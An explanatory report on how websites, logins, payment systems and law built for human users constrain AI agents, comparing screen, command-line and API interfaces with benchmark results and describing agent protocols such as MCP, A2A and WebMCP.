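# How Environments Built for Humans Shape and Constrain AI Agents

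## What it means for an environment to be built for humans

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot asked about running shoes answers with a list of models, while an agent can open a shop's website, pick a pair, type in the delivery address and pay. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, released by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, lists shopping for goods among the things agents already do. It also warns that agents' usefulness is limited by their ability to interact with external systems.

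Human-built environments are external systems whose designers assumed the user would be a person. The ones agents use are mostly websites, office software, bank accounts, payment cards and contracts. When a user tells an agent to buy size 9 running shoes for under $120, the agent runs into most of the consequences of that assumption.

### The agent loop

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools for acting. The model only produces output such as text. The scaffolding, or harness, turns that output into a click or a command and returns the result to the model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) represents the system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is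 the environment in which actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. It separates these parts because changing the harness or the environment can alter the result even if the model stays the same.

The parts work together in a loop. Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, describe it formally, with a shoe errand of their own (find all white shoes in size 10 and add them to a wishlist). At step t the agent has the intent i, the current observation oₜ, and a record of its earlier actions and observations. Its policy π, the rule that maps this information to a choice, selects the next action aₜ:

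π(aₜ | i, oₜ, a₁ … aₜ₋₁, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

The action moves the environment to a new state sₜ₊₁, the agent receives a new observation oₜ₊₁, and the loop starts again.

In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, the model returns instructions to click at a point 405 pixels across and 157 down, and then to type the word "penguin". The developer's program performs both actions, takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. An agent ordering shoes follows the same loop, checking a new screenshot after it searches, opens a product and chooses a size.

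### How an agent sees a page and acts on it

*Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide by Kulikowski and More on Google's site for web developers, lists three main forms in which a page can reach an agent.

A screenshot shows the page as the browser displays it. A vision model picks out the search bar, the price and the buttons, using colour and size as hints. The DOM (Document Object Model) is the tree of elements that the browser builds from the page's HTML code. If a "Buy Now" button sits inside the container for one product, the agent can infer that it belongs to that product. The accessibility tree is a condensed version of the page that browsers and operating systems produce for screen readers and other assistive technology. It keeps the role, name and state of each element and drops the styling. *TimeWarp* (2026) prints part of one for an old Wikipedia page, where a typical entry consists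 of an element number, the word "link", the link's name, and a note that it is clickable and visible.

A screenshot shows only what a person would see at that moment, so it omits the shoe sizes inside a closed dropdown menu. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from screenshots may also have to scroll to find a button that the page code already lists. The DOM usually contains this information, along with a great deal else. According to Lù and colleagues, it can exceed a million tokens in extreme cases. Tokens are the chunks of text that models read and developers pay for. At $2 per million tokens, a twenty-step task that reads a DOM of that size at every step costs about $40, a third of the shoe budget.

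The accessibility tree is much shorter than the HTML. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a single form field that takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of accessibility tree. But the tree depends on labels supplied by a site's developers, and on many sites these are missing. For example, if a designer styles a generic box to look like a button, the code still describes it as a generic box. Many agents therefore combine these forms. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents on computers and phones, however, uses only screenshots for its main results, because every application has a screen but not all of them expose clean structured data.

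There are also three ways for an agent to act. Through a graphical interface, it clicks and types as a person would, and can reach almost any control on the screen. On a command line, it issues text commands. In the set-up OpenAI describes, the model proposes a command, a separate program runs it, and the output goes back to the model. The third way is through an API, a defined set of requests through which one program uses another. A shop's API might accept the whole shoe order as one message with a product number, a size and an address. Zhu and Cai rate APIs as the most legible of an agent's interfaces, because the service can check each argument and record the request, but many applications have an incomplete API or none that outsiders can use. Lù and colleagues add that web APIs typically offer far fewer actions than the page does, and may lack even basic ones such as sorting a list of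 products.

Agents can mix these ways of seeing and acting. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts to operate the browser instead of requesting clicks one at a time, but the scripts still press buttons that a designer laid out for people. The choice of method affects how often agents succeed, but it does little to change what shops, banks and courts require of a buyer.

### Four assumptions about the user

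Designers of ordinary software assume that the user sees a page as people do. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, call this kind of interaction perception-driven, meaning that people look, infer what the screen leaves out, and recover when they guess wrong. A greyed-out shoe size and a menu that opens under the pointer both rely on this. Kulikowski and More call sites with complex hover effects and shifting layouts "functionally broken" for agents. That overstates the problem a little, since agents do get through such pages, though with more effort and mistakes.

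Environments built for humans are also designed for users who act at human speed. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes the web's access model as based on the assumption that each visitor is a single person who moves at a human pace and is socially and legally accountable for what they do. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists "inhuman request rates" among the signals that sites have used to identify automated visitors. An agent that checks the price of one shoe at thirty shops within a minute produces that signal, even though it serves one buyer.

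Environments built for humans also rely on legal identity, an invention that *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) traces to the growth of trade and cities, when people could no longer rely on dealing with well-known locals. The paper notes that even credit rating agencies could not work without it. Agents have no such system of identity and registration. Finance depends especially heavily on identity. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes traditional financial infrastructure as designed around identifiable legal persons, accounts and workflows that humans authorise.

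The last assumption is that the user is present when something is authorised. This differs from identity, because a user whose identity has been verified may still be absent. The documentation of AP2, an open protocol for agent payments that Google announced in September 2025, says that existing payment systems' rules on authentication, authorisation and liability all assume a person who deals directly with a trusted page or app. One of its examples is the instruction "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100", which the agent may have to carry out while the user is away.

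Bandara and colleagues argue that no one set out to exclude machines, and that the web's human bias built up over three decades from decisions that were each reasonable in isolation. This seems mostly right, though their paper includes exceptions. Site owners have published instructions for search-engine crawlers in a file named robots.txt since 1994, and they use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, to keep bots out. They adopted these measures with crawlers and scrapers in mind, before they had to consider assistants running errands for customers.

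### Hidden constraints

A hidden constraint is a limit on agents that follows from one of these assumptions and that nobody wrote as a rule for AI. The idea draws partly on *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007), a legal essay about barriers that regulate conduct without help from the law. Some barriers are explicit, like a fence that an owner puts up to keep people off the land. Others, which Surden calls latent, happen to make some conduct too difficult to engage in widely. For example, the effort of gathering and analysing scattered information long protected people's anonymity. Hidden constraints are latent in much the same way, but they apply only to agents and need not protect anyone.

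"Hidden" refers to where the limit comes from, not whether it is secret. Pattison and colleagues report that platforms often block or degrade agents in secret, but somebody still wrote those rules. Banks have also begun to shut external agents out of customer accounts, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which is a deliberate decision too.

Several other kinds of limit can look identical from the outside, since in every case the shoes fail to arrive:

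- **A limit on the model's ability.** The model misreads 9½ as 9 on a clear page.
- **A trained disposition**, meaning a habit that the developer put into the model. The Computer-Using Agent that OpenAI released in January 2025 asked the user before it entered login details or answered a CAPTCHA. An agent that halts for this reason may be perfectly able to go on.
- **A deliberate safeguard** that someone places around the agent. Examples are a sandbox (an isolated environment that contains the damage from mistakes), a list of permitted sites, or a cap on the number of steps. OpenAI's sample code gives up after twenty responses. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, on an early browsing agent, takes the purchase of new shoes as its example of a risky task and describes a policy of safeguards, such as explicit confirmation, for actions like completing a purchase.

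Zhu and Cai's separation of model from environment suggests a rough test, in which only the environment changes while the model, harness and instructions stay fixed. If the agent then succeeds, the limit lay in the environment, and the remaining question is whether anyone put it there with machines in mind. The test is least clear when the limit also depends on the model's ability. A size button with no label in the code may stop one model, while a model with better vision reads it from the screenshot. This limit still fits the definition, because adding the label would remove it for both models.

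A login page can limit an agent in several ways. The password field is a rule against strangers, and an agent that has the password gets past it. The code the site then sends to the account holder's phone is a hidden constraint, because the step's designer assumed that the person logging in would have the phone. The site's terms may also forbid automated access, which is a written rule, and the agent may stop because its developer trained it to hand logins back to the user, which is a disposition. Much of the technology behind logins also assumes a human user. *AI Identity* (2026) describes OAuth and SAML, two widely used standards, as designs for humans at browsers.

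None of the usual spending caps meets the definition. The $120 in the user's request is an instruction. A $120 limit on a card number that the user sets aside for the agent is a deliberate safeguard. The credit limit on the user's ordinary card applies to whoever spends with it, person or program, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about which one is shopping. A bank's policy of declining bursts of small purchases because no person shops that fast would come closer to meeting the definition.

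The slow web form is the hardest of these cases. Suppose the shop spreads its returns form over five pages only because nobody tidied it up. Each page requires at least one more pass through the agent's loop, so the form is a hidden constraint on the agent, though a weak one. The form's tedium also puts some customers off returning shoes, without the shop knowing. This is a latent constraint of Surden's kind, and it does not hold for an agent, which does not get bored. Surden warned that new technology can remove such constraints suddenly, and here that loss may matter more than the agent's delay.

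### The shoe order, point by point

The table follows the order from the product page to the question of who answers for it.

| Point in the order | The person the designers expected | Kind of limit on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shop: product page | Someone who opens the size menu and sees what is in stock | Hidden constraint (perception) |
| Shop: traffic filter | One visitor at reading speed | Rule against bots that relies on the speed assumption |
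| Shop: CAPTCHA | Someone with human eyesight and judgement | Rule against bots |
| Account: sign-up | Someone who can give a legal name and accept terms | Hidden constraint (legal identity) |
| Account: login code | The account holder, phone in hand | Hidden constraint (presence) |
| Card network: payment | The cardholder, pressing "buy" on a trusted page | Hidden constraint (presence) |
| Card network: bank's challenge | The cardholder, ready to reply | Hidden constraint (presence) |
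| Law: terms of service | A customer who uses the site in person | Written rule, where the terms ban automated access |
| Law: contract and liability | A person or firm that can owe money and be sued | Hidden constraint (legal identity) |

The traffic filter is hard to classify because someone deliberately wrote it to block machines, but it catches the shoe buyer's agent by accident. Bandara and colleagues point out that sites cannot tell a personal agent from a malicious bot or a crawler that gathers training data.

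The bank may challenge a card payment through 3-D Secure, an anti-theft check that asks the cardholder to confirm an online purchase. In AP2's design, this challenge still goes to the user, on a page or app that the parties trust, even when an agent has done all the shopping. If the user is asleep, the order waits or fails. But a hidden constraint like this can be worth keeping, because it also gives the user a chance to reject a bad choice by the agent, such as the wrong pair of shoes, before the purchase goes through.

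The law can constrain an agent even if every screen lets it through. Legislators and courts developed existing law to govern humans and human organisations, as *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes, and an agent is neither. Even if a user is entitled to shop at a site, the agent may need the platform's permission as well as the user's. Pattison and colleagues see this standard taking shape in a US lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. If the wrong shoes arrive, the agent has no money for a refund and cannot be sued. According to AP2's documentation, the loss could fall on the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer or the firms that process the payment, and current payment systems cannot determine which of them is responsible.

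## How screens, commands and APIs change what agents can do

Researchers have measured the effect of interfaces better than most other effects of human-built environments, because they can give an agent the same task through a screen and through text commands, then compare how often it succeeds and how much the task costs. Lù and colleagues emphasize cost. They estimate that a twenty-step task would cost $40 at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 if the agent read a million tokens of page code at each step.

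### What reading a page costs now

That price has gone up for the strongest models. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model for technical work, lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, four times as much, so the same task would cost $160. But cache reads, which reuse text the model processed in a recent request, cost only $0.20 per million tokens. If the web page never changed, the first reading would cost $8 and each of the other nineteen would cost $0.20, or $11.80 in total. Pages change as the agent works on them, and a cache only helps with text that stays the same, so the input bill for a real task of this size should fall between $11.80 and $160.

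Typical tasks are much smaller than this. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents that serve different kinds of users, reports the costs of eight models over roughly 3,000 runs. The average run cost $1.60 at list prices, and averages for individual models ranged from $0.26 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to $3.26 for Kimi K3. The actual costs were lower because 68% of the input tokens came from the cache, and these figures don't include the discount for cached tokens. The choice of model affected the cost more than the number of steps did.

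The $40 figure is about 25 times the $1.60 average cost of a run on this benchmark, so it is more useful as a warning against feeding raw page code to a model than as an estimate of what agents cost to run. The average doesn't show how much of that cost comes from using the screen. Measuring that would require running the same tasks another way.

### The same task through different interfaces

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared screen agents with command-line agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, such as renaming three tracks in the audio editor Audacity. Both kinds of agent received the same instructions and starting files, and the same program checked the final state. The screen agents saw screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll and type. The command-line agents worked through "skills", ready-made operations that a toolkit called CLI-Anything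 provides for each application. They could not write their own code to edit the files directly.

The best screen agent, running on GPT-5.4, fully completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2% but was much faster, taking 188 seconds per task compared with 456. The results varied widely by type of work. In the Chrome browser, the screen agent completed 88.2% of tasks and the command-line agent 35.3%. In the game engine Godot, the command-line agent completed every task and the screen agent 84.2%. The command-line agent even did slightly better in visual design, where many tasks mainly involve shapes, labels and connectors that a program can set directly.

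Zhou and colleagues then found that the original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the checkpoints, the individual facts that the checking program verifies. (An agent can pass a larger share of tasks than this if the tasks it fails contain more checkpoints.) When the researchers repaired the missing skills, command-line success rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. Because the tasks stayed the same, the 21-point gain suggests that missing skills were a main cause of the deficit. In a random sample of 80 failed command-line runs, the researchers attributed 93.8% to skills that were missing or did not work as documented. A typical smaller problem was that the command-line agent had to guess a default name that the application fills in on screen.

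The 69.3% can't be fairly compared with the screen agent's 59.1%, because the researchers used the checking program's own requirements to decide what to repair, and the screen agents had no comparable help. The researchers call the 69.3% a diagnostic upper bound. Missing skills are also not the only limit on performance. With the original skills, Codex completed only 24.3% of tasks on GPT-5.4, half its score on GPT-5.5, so the better model evidently got more out of the same incomplete set of operations.

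The ban on writing code also matters, because it left agents unable to work around a gap. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, April 2026) lifted that ban and compared agents on 729 tasks in three business platforms: ServiceNow (which handles IT requests), GitLab (which hosts software projects) and ERPNext (which manages a company's resources). The web agent operated a browser. The terminal agent wrote and ran its own code against the platform's API. The tool-use agent could only call operations from existing servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for offering actions to agents. Each comparison used the same model for every agent, and the comparisons for two models also included a hybrid agent with both a browser and a terminal.

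| Model | Tool-use agent | Web agent | Terminal agent | Hybrid agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 72.0%, $1.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 81.4%, $2.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | not reported |

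The percentages are success rates and the dollar amounts are average costs per task. For three of the four models, the web and terminal agents succeeded almost equally often, but the web agents cost two to eight times as much.

One task, similar to the shoe errand, was to order an iPad Pro from a company catalogue. The tool-use agent found the item but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket. The web agent reached the catalogue page but got lost in an embedded frame. The terminal agent first sent badly formatted requests to the wrong addresses, then read the error messages, tried other addresses and completed the order at about a tenth of the web agent's cost.

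More tools would not necessarily have helped the tool-use agent. With GPT-5.4, it completed 62.8% of tasks on ERPNext with seven general tools, and 18.5% on ServiceNow with 83 narrow ones. When Bechard and colleagues gave it a single general tool that could send any API request, it closed nearly all of the gap with the terminal agent. So most of the terminal agent's advantage seems to come from free access to the API rather than from the terminal itself.

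Some tasks that work in the browser fail from the terminal. For example, ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which takes two clicks in the browser. The terminal agent found what looked like the right API address and received a reply reporting success, but nothing changed, because the feature depends on cookies in the browser session. The agent failed every task that required this feature. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent solved 55 ServiceNow tasks that the web agent failed, and the web agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Always choosing the right agent for each task would have raised the success rate to 89.1%. The hybrid agent, which could use both the browser and the terminal, reached only 72.1% with the same model because it used the browser for 82% of its actions, including jobs that the terminal does better. With Claude Opus 4.6, it reached 83.0%,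 the best result on ServiceNow.

Phones also have a command line. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that used it through the Android Debug Bridge, a tool for developers, without seeing the screen. To delete a video from a folder, a screen agent needed seven steps and a command-line agent needed three: list the files, delete the video, and list the files again. In results from June 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 71.8% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a standard phone benchmark, and 51.9% of the tasks the paper used from the harder MobileWorld. The best screen agent the researchers re-ran scored 69.3% and 43.2%.

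This is weaker evidence about interfaces than the enterprise comparison. The screen agents ran on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the leading command-line agent ran on a frontier model, so the model and the interface changed together. On MobileWorld, the command-line agents could also query the databases behind the apps and run commands on the servers, which no shop lets a customer's assistant do.

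Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, avoided the problem of missing operations by building the software themselves. They tested the same model with on-screen controls and with a text API that offered the same operations, using four tasks from November 2026 that are unusual for a computer-use agent. The scores for the two interfaces differed by at most four points on each task, and the model scored higher with the screen on two of the four. It scored 85.2 with the screen and 83.9 with the API on finding the way through a 3D scene, 63.4 and 67.4 on reaching a place with the help of a guide, 28.1 and 26.7 on marking a part such as a drawer handle in a 3D scan, and 94.6 and 95.8 on picking out moving objects in a video.

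The experiment suggests that a current model loses little accuracy when it has to look at a screen and click. It is less informative about ordinary websites because Aggarwal and Welleck designed the screens for the task and had no reason to add pop-ups or hidden menus.

### Why the results disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from how much of each task the agent could do through the text interface. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten desktop applications. The agent completed 70.65% through the screen, 53.23% through MCP tools and 75.12% with both. The "GUI-only" agent could also run shell commands, so its score probably overstates what an agent can do through the screen alone. Yan and colleagues attributed 48% of the failures with MCP tools to functions that the tools did not cover. Agents using the screen did better in this study,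 in the matched desktop benchmark with its original skills, and against the tool-use agents on the business platforms. In all three cases, the agents they were compared with had to work from a limited list of operations prepared in advance. Where the agent could use a full API, or where the API offered the same operations as the screen, the two approaches performed nearly equally.

The measured gap between command-line and screen agents depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On AndroidWorld, whose tasks were written for agents that use the screen, the best command-line agent led the best re-run screen agent by 2.5 points. Gu and colleagues then wrote 45 task templates to favour the command line, such as deleting every installation file in a folder or finding out whether anyone had texted during yesterday's meetings. On these, the command-line agents scored 60.7% to 68.9% and the screen agents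 22.2% to 33.3%. The researchers are open about this purpose, and they reasonably object that older benchmarks, written for screens, leave out jobs that nobody would attempt by tapping. Neither set of tasks shows how often users want each kind of job done, so the size of the gap in everyday use remains unknown.

Comparisons between screen agents and agents with tools also go out of date quickly. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the screen agent completed 90.4% of tasks that took a person up to five steps but only 35.6% of those that took more than ten. The agent with MCP tools fell much less, from 63.0% to 40.0%, so it did better on the long tasks. Long sequences of clicks were a serious weakness for a model from early 2025. Aggarwal and Welleck cite earlier work in which the gap between screen-only agents and agents with API help narrowed over successive generations of Claude.

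On the business platforms, web and terminal agents had similar success rates for most models. The clearest difference was cost, which studies that report only success can miss. Using the browser costs more because each click gives the model another accessibility tree or screenshot to process. To filter a list in ServiceNow, the hybrid agent made 30 to 50 browser calls and often ran out of turns, while the terminal agent wrote the filter into a URL and needed only a few calls.

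Combining interfaces can avoid some of this loss. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 9 billion parameters to switch between the screen and commands. Its score on the desktop benchmark OSWorld was 16.8 percentage points higher than with the screen alone, and it used 57% fewer steps and 44% fewer tokens. Some of that gain may come from the extra training rather than the combined interface.

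### A passing limit or a lasting one?

The best evidence that the screen is a temporary constraint is agents' progress on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. According to Zhu and Cai, the best agent in the original study completed less than 12.2% of the tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. In WebArena, an early benchmark of web tasks, the best agent completed 14.41% and people 78.24%. Both sets of scores are now out of date. By August 2026, the top agent on the revised version of OSWorld had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

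Epoch AI, a research group, warns that OSWorld's tasks have changed over time and that agents can do much of the benchmark with little or no use of the graphical interface, so a high score could reflect good scripting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, also on Yutori's list, addresses most of this concern about scripting because it scored 86.0% working from the screen a person would see, without the accessibility tree and without running code. The screens did not become easier for agents to use in the meantime.

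Longer tasks leave more room for failure. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that, according to Epoch AI, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Most published scores give partial credit. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% when every checkpoint of a task must pass. Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading for that run. Steel.dev also lists Simular's Sai, which fully completed 28.25% of tasks at $15.70 per task, ten times the average cost of a run in *PersonaCUABench*.

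Scores and speed have both kept improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra earned a partial score of 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These times are based on simulated response times. On OSWorld 2.1, a later version, Anthropic reports partial scores of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

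Web tasks look harder, at least in the newest benchmark. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) contains 300 tasks in 20 web applications modelled on services such as Slack, Airbnb and Google Flights. In November 2026, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 shared the best result, 62.3%. The best agents with a generic browser set-up reached 30.3%. The gap can't be attributed to the browser alone, because those agents also ran on different models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma4 31B). Also, 79 of the tasks depend on audio or video, which is a different difficulty from finding the right control on a page.

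In two sets of tests, most of the screen agents' remaining failures came from mistakes in reasoning or procedure, rather than the trouble with controls that an interface made for agents would most obviously fix. In Yan and colleagues' tests, imprecise clicks and elements the agent could not find made up less than 7% of the screen agent's failures, while weak reasoning made up 73%. Trouble with controls was more common in the matched desktop benchmark, where 38.7% of the sampled screen failures involved finding the right menu or control. In the rest, the agent got the procedure wrong, for instance by skipping a confirmation. Better models have helped with all of these problems so far and should continue to.

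Cost is a better reason to expect a lasting constraint. Cheaper tokens make both clicking and API calls cheaper, so the ratio between their costs could persist even when each costs only cents. Under the definition used earlier, this makes the ordinary screen a weak hidden constraint, like the returns form spread over five pages. The difference matters little to someone buying one pair of shoes, but at the Gemini 3.1 Pro prices in the enterprise comparison, a company that runs a million such tasks a month would pay $690,000 for web agents and $90,000 for terminal agents.

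The lack of operations in text interfaces may be temporary for software that runs on the agent's own machine. In work by Shi and colleagues, a coding agent installed 16 desktop applications and found, adapted or wrote text commands for them. But an outside agent can't add a missing ordering function to the API on a shop's server, however good its model is, and the shop may also refuse requests that arrive too often. Gu and colleagues found, for example, that shopping cart totals appear on the phone's screen but aren't available through any public API. As models improve, the owner's decisions about what to expose should matter more, relative to the agent's skill with a mouse.

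Lù and colleagues warn that an agent with a sufficiently powerful API key can bypass the password prompts and two-factor checks that a person would meet on the page. Bechard and colleagues advise platforms to make everything a user can do through the interface possible through the API too. Lù and colleagues instead propose an interface for agents that could offer more actions than today's web APIs, but fewer than a person has on the page.

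## Protocols and interfaces made for agents

An online shop can publish a list of actions, such as finding a shoe or adding it to a basket, that agents can call by name instead of navigating its pages. The best-established format for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Newer protocols let one agent pass work to another, or let a web page declare which actions an agent can take on it.

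### One tool call, step by step

An MCP exchange involves a model, a client and a server. The client is part of the AI application that runs the model, and the server is a program that offers a company's tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, includes a shopping basket among its examples. In a shoe shop with a server of this kind, adding a pair to the basket would work like this:

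1. The client sends the server a request called `tools/list`.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool. The definition of `add_item` contains its name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that lists the arguments and their types, in this case a basket number and a product number.
3. The client gives the definitions to the model, which picks `add_item` and fills in both arguments.
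4. The client sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request.
5. The server checks the arguments, runs the shop's own code and returns a result, such as a confirmation that the shoes are in the basket.
6. The client passes the result to the model, which chooses the next action.

The model gets the basket number from an earlier call to `create_basket`. It has to repeat the number in every call because the current protocol keeps no session linking one call to the next. If customers log in, the server should also check on each call that the caller is allowed to use that basket, so that knowing the number is not enough.

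When a call fails because of a bad argument, the error message can help the model correct it. In the specification's example, a model that requests a departure date in the past receives a message with the rule it broke and the current date. A tool can also stop partway to ask the user a question. The server returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The version of the protocol released in July 2026 made this easier to support. In the announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the head of product at Supabase, a database company, says its tools will be able to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data.

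### Passing work to another agent

MCP suits jobs that a company can break into defined actions. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, is for handing a whole job to someone else's agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how it works. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file at a fixed address on its website that describes what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which can be as loose as "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls". The receiving agent either answers at once or opens a task.

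A task has a state that the first agent can follow. It starts as submitted or working and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause because the receiving agent needs more information or a login. The receiving agent returns whatever the task produces, such as the route, as an "artifact".

A2A differs from MCP mainly in treating the other agent as opaque. The agent that delegates the work does not learn which model, tools or plan the other one uses. An MCP server's code is hidden too, but an MCP call at least specifies one action and its arguments. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols, presents agents' ability to delegate "without a human brokering the handoff" as an advantage. But it also means that nobody may be watching when the other agent turns a vague request into a specific action.

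Eon, a cloud data company, ran into a related problem when it put three of its specialist agents behind A2A. Its account in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026) reports that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer, though Eon would choose A2A again.

### Web pages that declare their own actions

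An MCP server normally runs separately from a site's web pages. *Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) presents VOIX, a research framework that puts the tools on the page itself by adding two elements to its HTML. A "tool" element declares an action with its parameters and a description, and a "context" element gives the current state in plain text, such as the items on a to-do list. A browser extension sends only these elements and the user's request to a model the user has chosen. When the model picks a tool, the extension triggers the page's own code. The website doesn't receive the user's conversation with the model.

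In a three-day test, six teams, 16 developers in all, each built a working application with VOIX. Schultze and colleagues then timed 11 tasks in three of the applications. Rotating a triangle in a drawing program took 1.1 seconds with VOIX and 89 seconds with Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, while an agent using the research framework BrowserGym failed to do it. Creating a week's workout plan took 14 seconds with VOIX, almost four minutes with Comet and 21 minutes with BrowserGym.

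These timings are a best case for VOIX, because the developers had already written tools that fit the tasks. Schultze and colleagues acknowledge that choosing tools for a real site is hard. Tools that copy single clicks save little time, while a tool that completes a whole goal fails when the user wants something slightly different. Developers may also add a feature to the visible page and forget to add the matching tool, which would recreate the gaps that held back command-line agents on desktop software.

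WebMCP is a similar idea backed by a major browser maker. According to PPC Land (2026), a site can offer tools to agents by writing JavaScript functions or annotating its existing HTML forms. *Intent to Experiment*, the Chrome team's notice of its trial, describes actions taking place through an interface that the site controls and shares with the agent and user. A shopper could therefore watch the agent add items to the basket.

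WebMCP is still a draft. Google's Chrome team released an early preview in February 2026, and *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that a public trial runs from Chrome version 149 to 156, while Firefox and Safari have not committed to it. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page listed a trial in its Edge browser, expiring on November 17, 2026. Chrome has already moved the feature to a different place in the browser's programming interface, so many guides are wrong. In October, Chrome for Developers (2026) still described it as subject to change. Technical notes from the AI Knowledge Representation Community Group at the W3C, the main standards body for the web, urge people to comment before the design is too widely used to change.

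### Who runs the protocols and who uses them

Anthropic and Google no longer run MCP and A2A alone. The Agentic AI Foundation, which launched in December 2025 under the non-profit Linux Foundation, hosts MCP and took over A2A in August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among the foundation's key backers. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 member organisations in October. A W3C community group is developing WebMCP, but the group's reports are not official web standards.

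MCP has the most evidence of use. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported a fourfold rise in monthly downloads that year. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a protocol, since automated systems can fetch the same package many times. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries its customers run each month, which is more informative than download counts.

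Major software firms have also built MCP into their products. GitHub (2026) had its server ready for the July version of MCP before the official release, and Figma's server lets agents put designs on its canvas. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare support MCP on their cloud platforms. Salesforce has gone further by making its key software available directly to agents through Headless 360. Axios' *Software needs to evolve to make way for the agents* quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, who expects all software will have to work without a screen. Levie and other software executives have products to sell to this market, so their forecasts are weaker evidence than what they have already built.

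It is less clear how widely A2A is used. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use in several industries, but Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. Both can be true, because an organisation can support a standard without relying on it.

### Giving agents fewer powers than people

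MCP standardises the format of a tool call but leaves each company to decide what its tools do. Lù and colleagues give the example of a tool for reading a file, which might ask for an owner and a project name on GitHub but a project number on GitLab. They propose an Agentic Web Interface (AWI), through which agents would find the same basic actions on every website. They deliberately offer no prototype, only six principles:

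1. Standardised: experts agree on the structure of the interface and the actions it supports.
2. Human-centric: the interface preserves people's agency, safety and privacy, so a user can pause the agent and change the task.
3. Safe: access controls and other guardrails protect users and websites against malicious agents, malicious content and disastrous mistakes.
4. Optimal representations: the agent receives what it needs for the task and little else, and can specify, for example, the resolution of an image.
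5. Efficient to host: agents' visits do not add to the site's total computing load.
6. Developer-friendly: the interface works with the systems a website already has.

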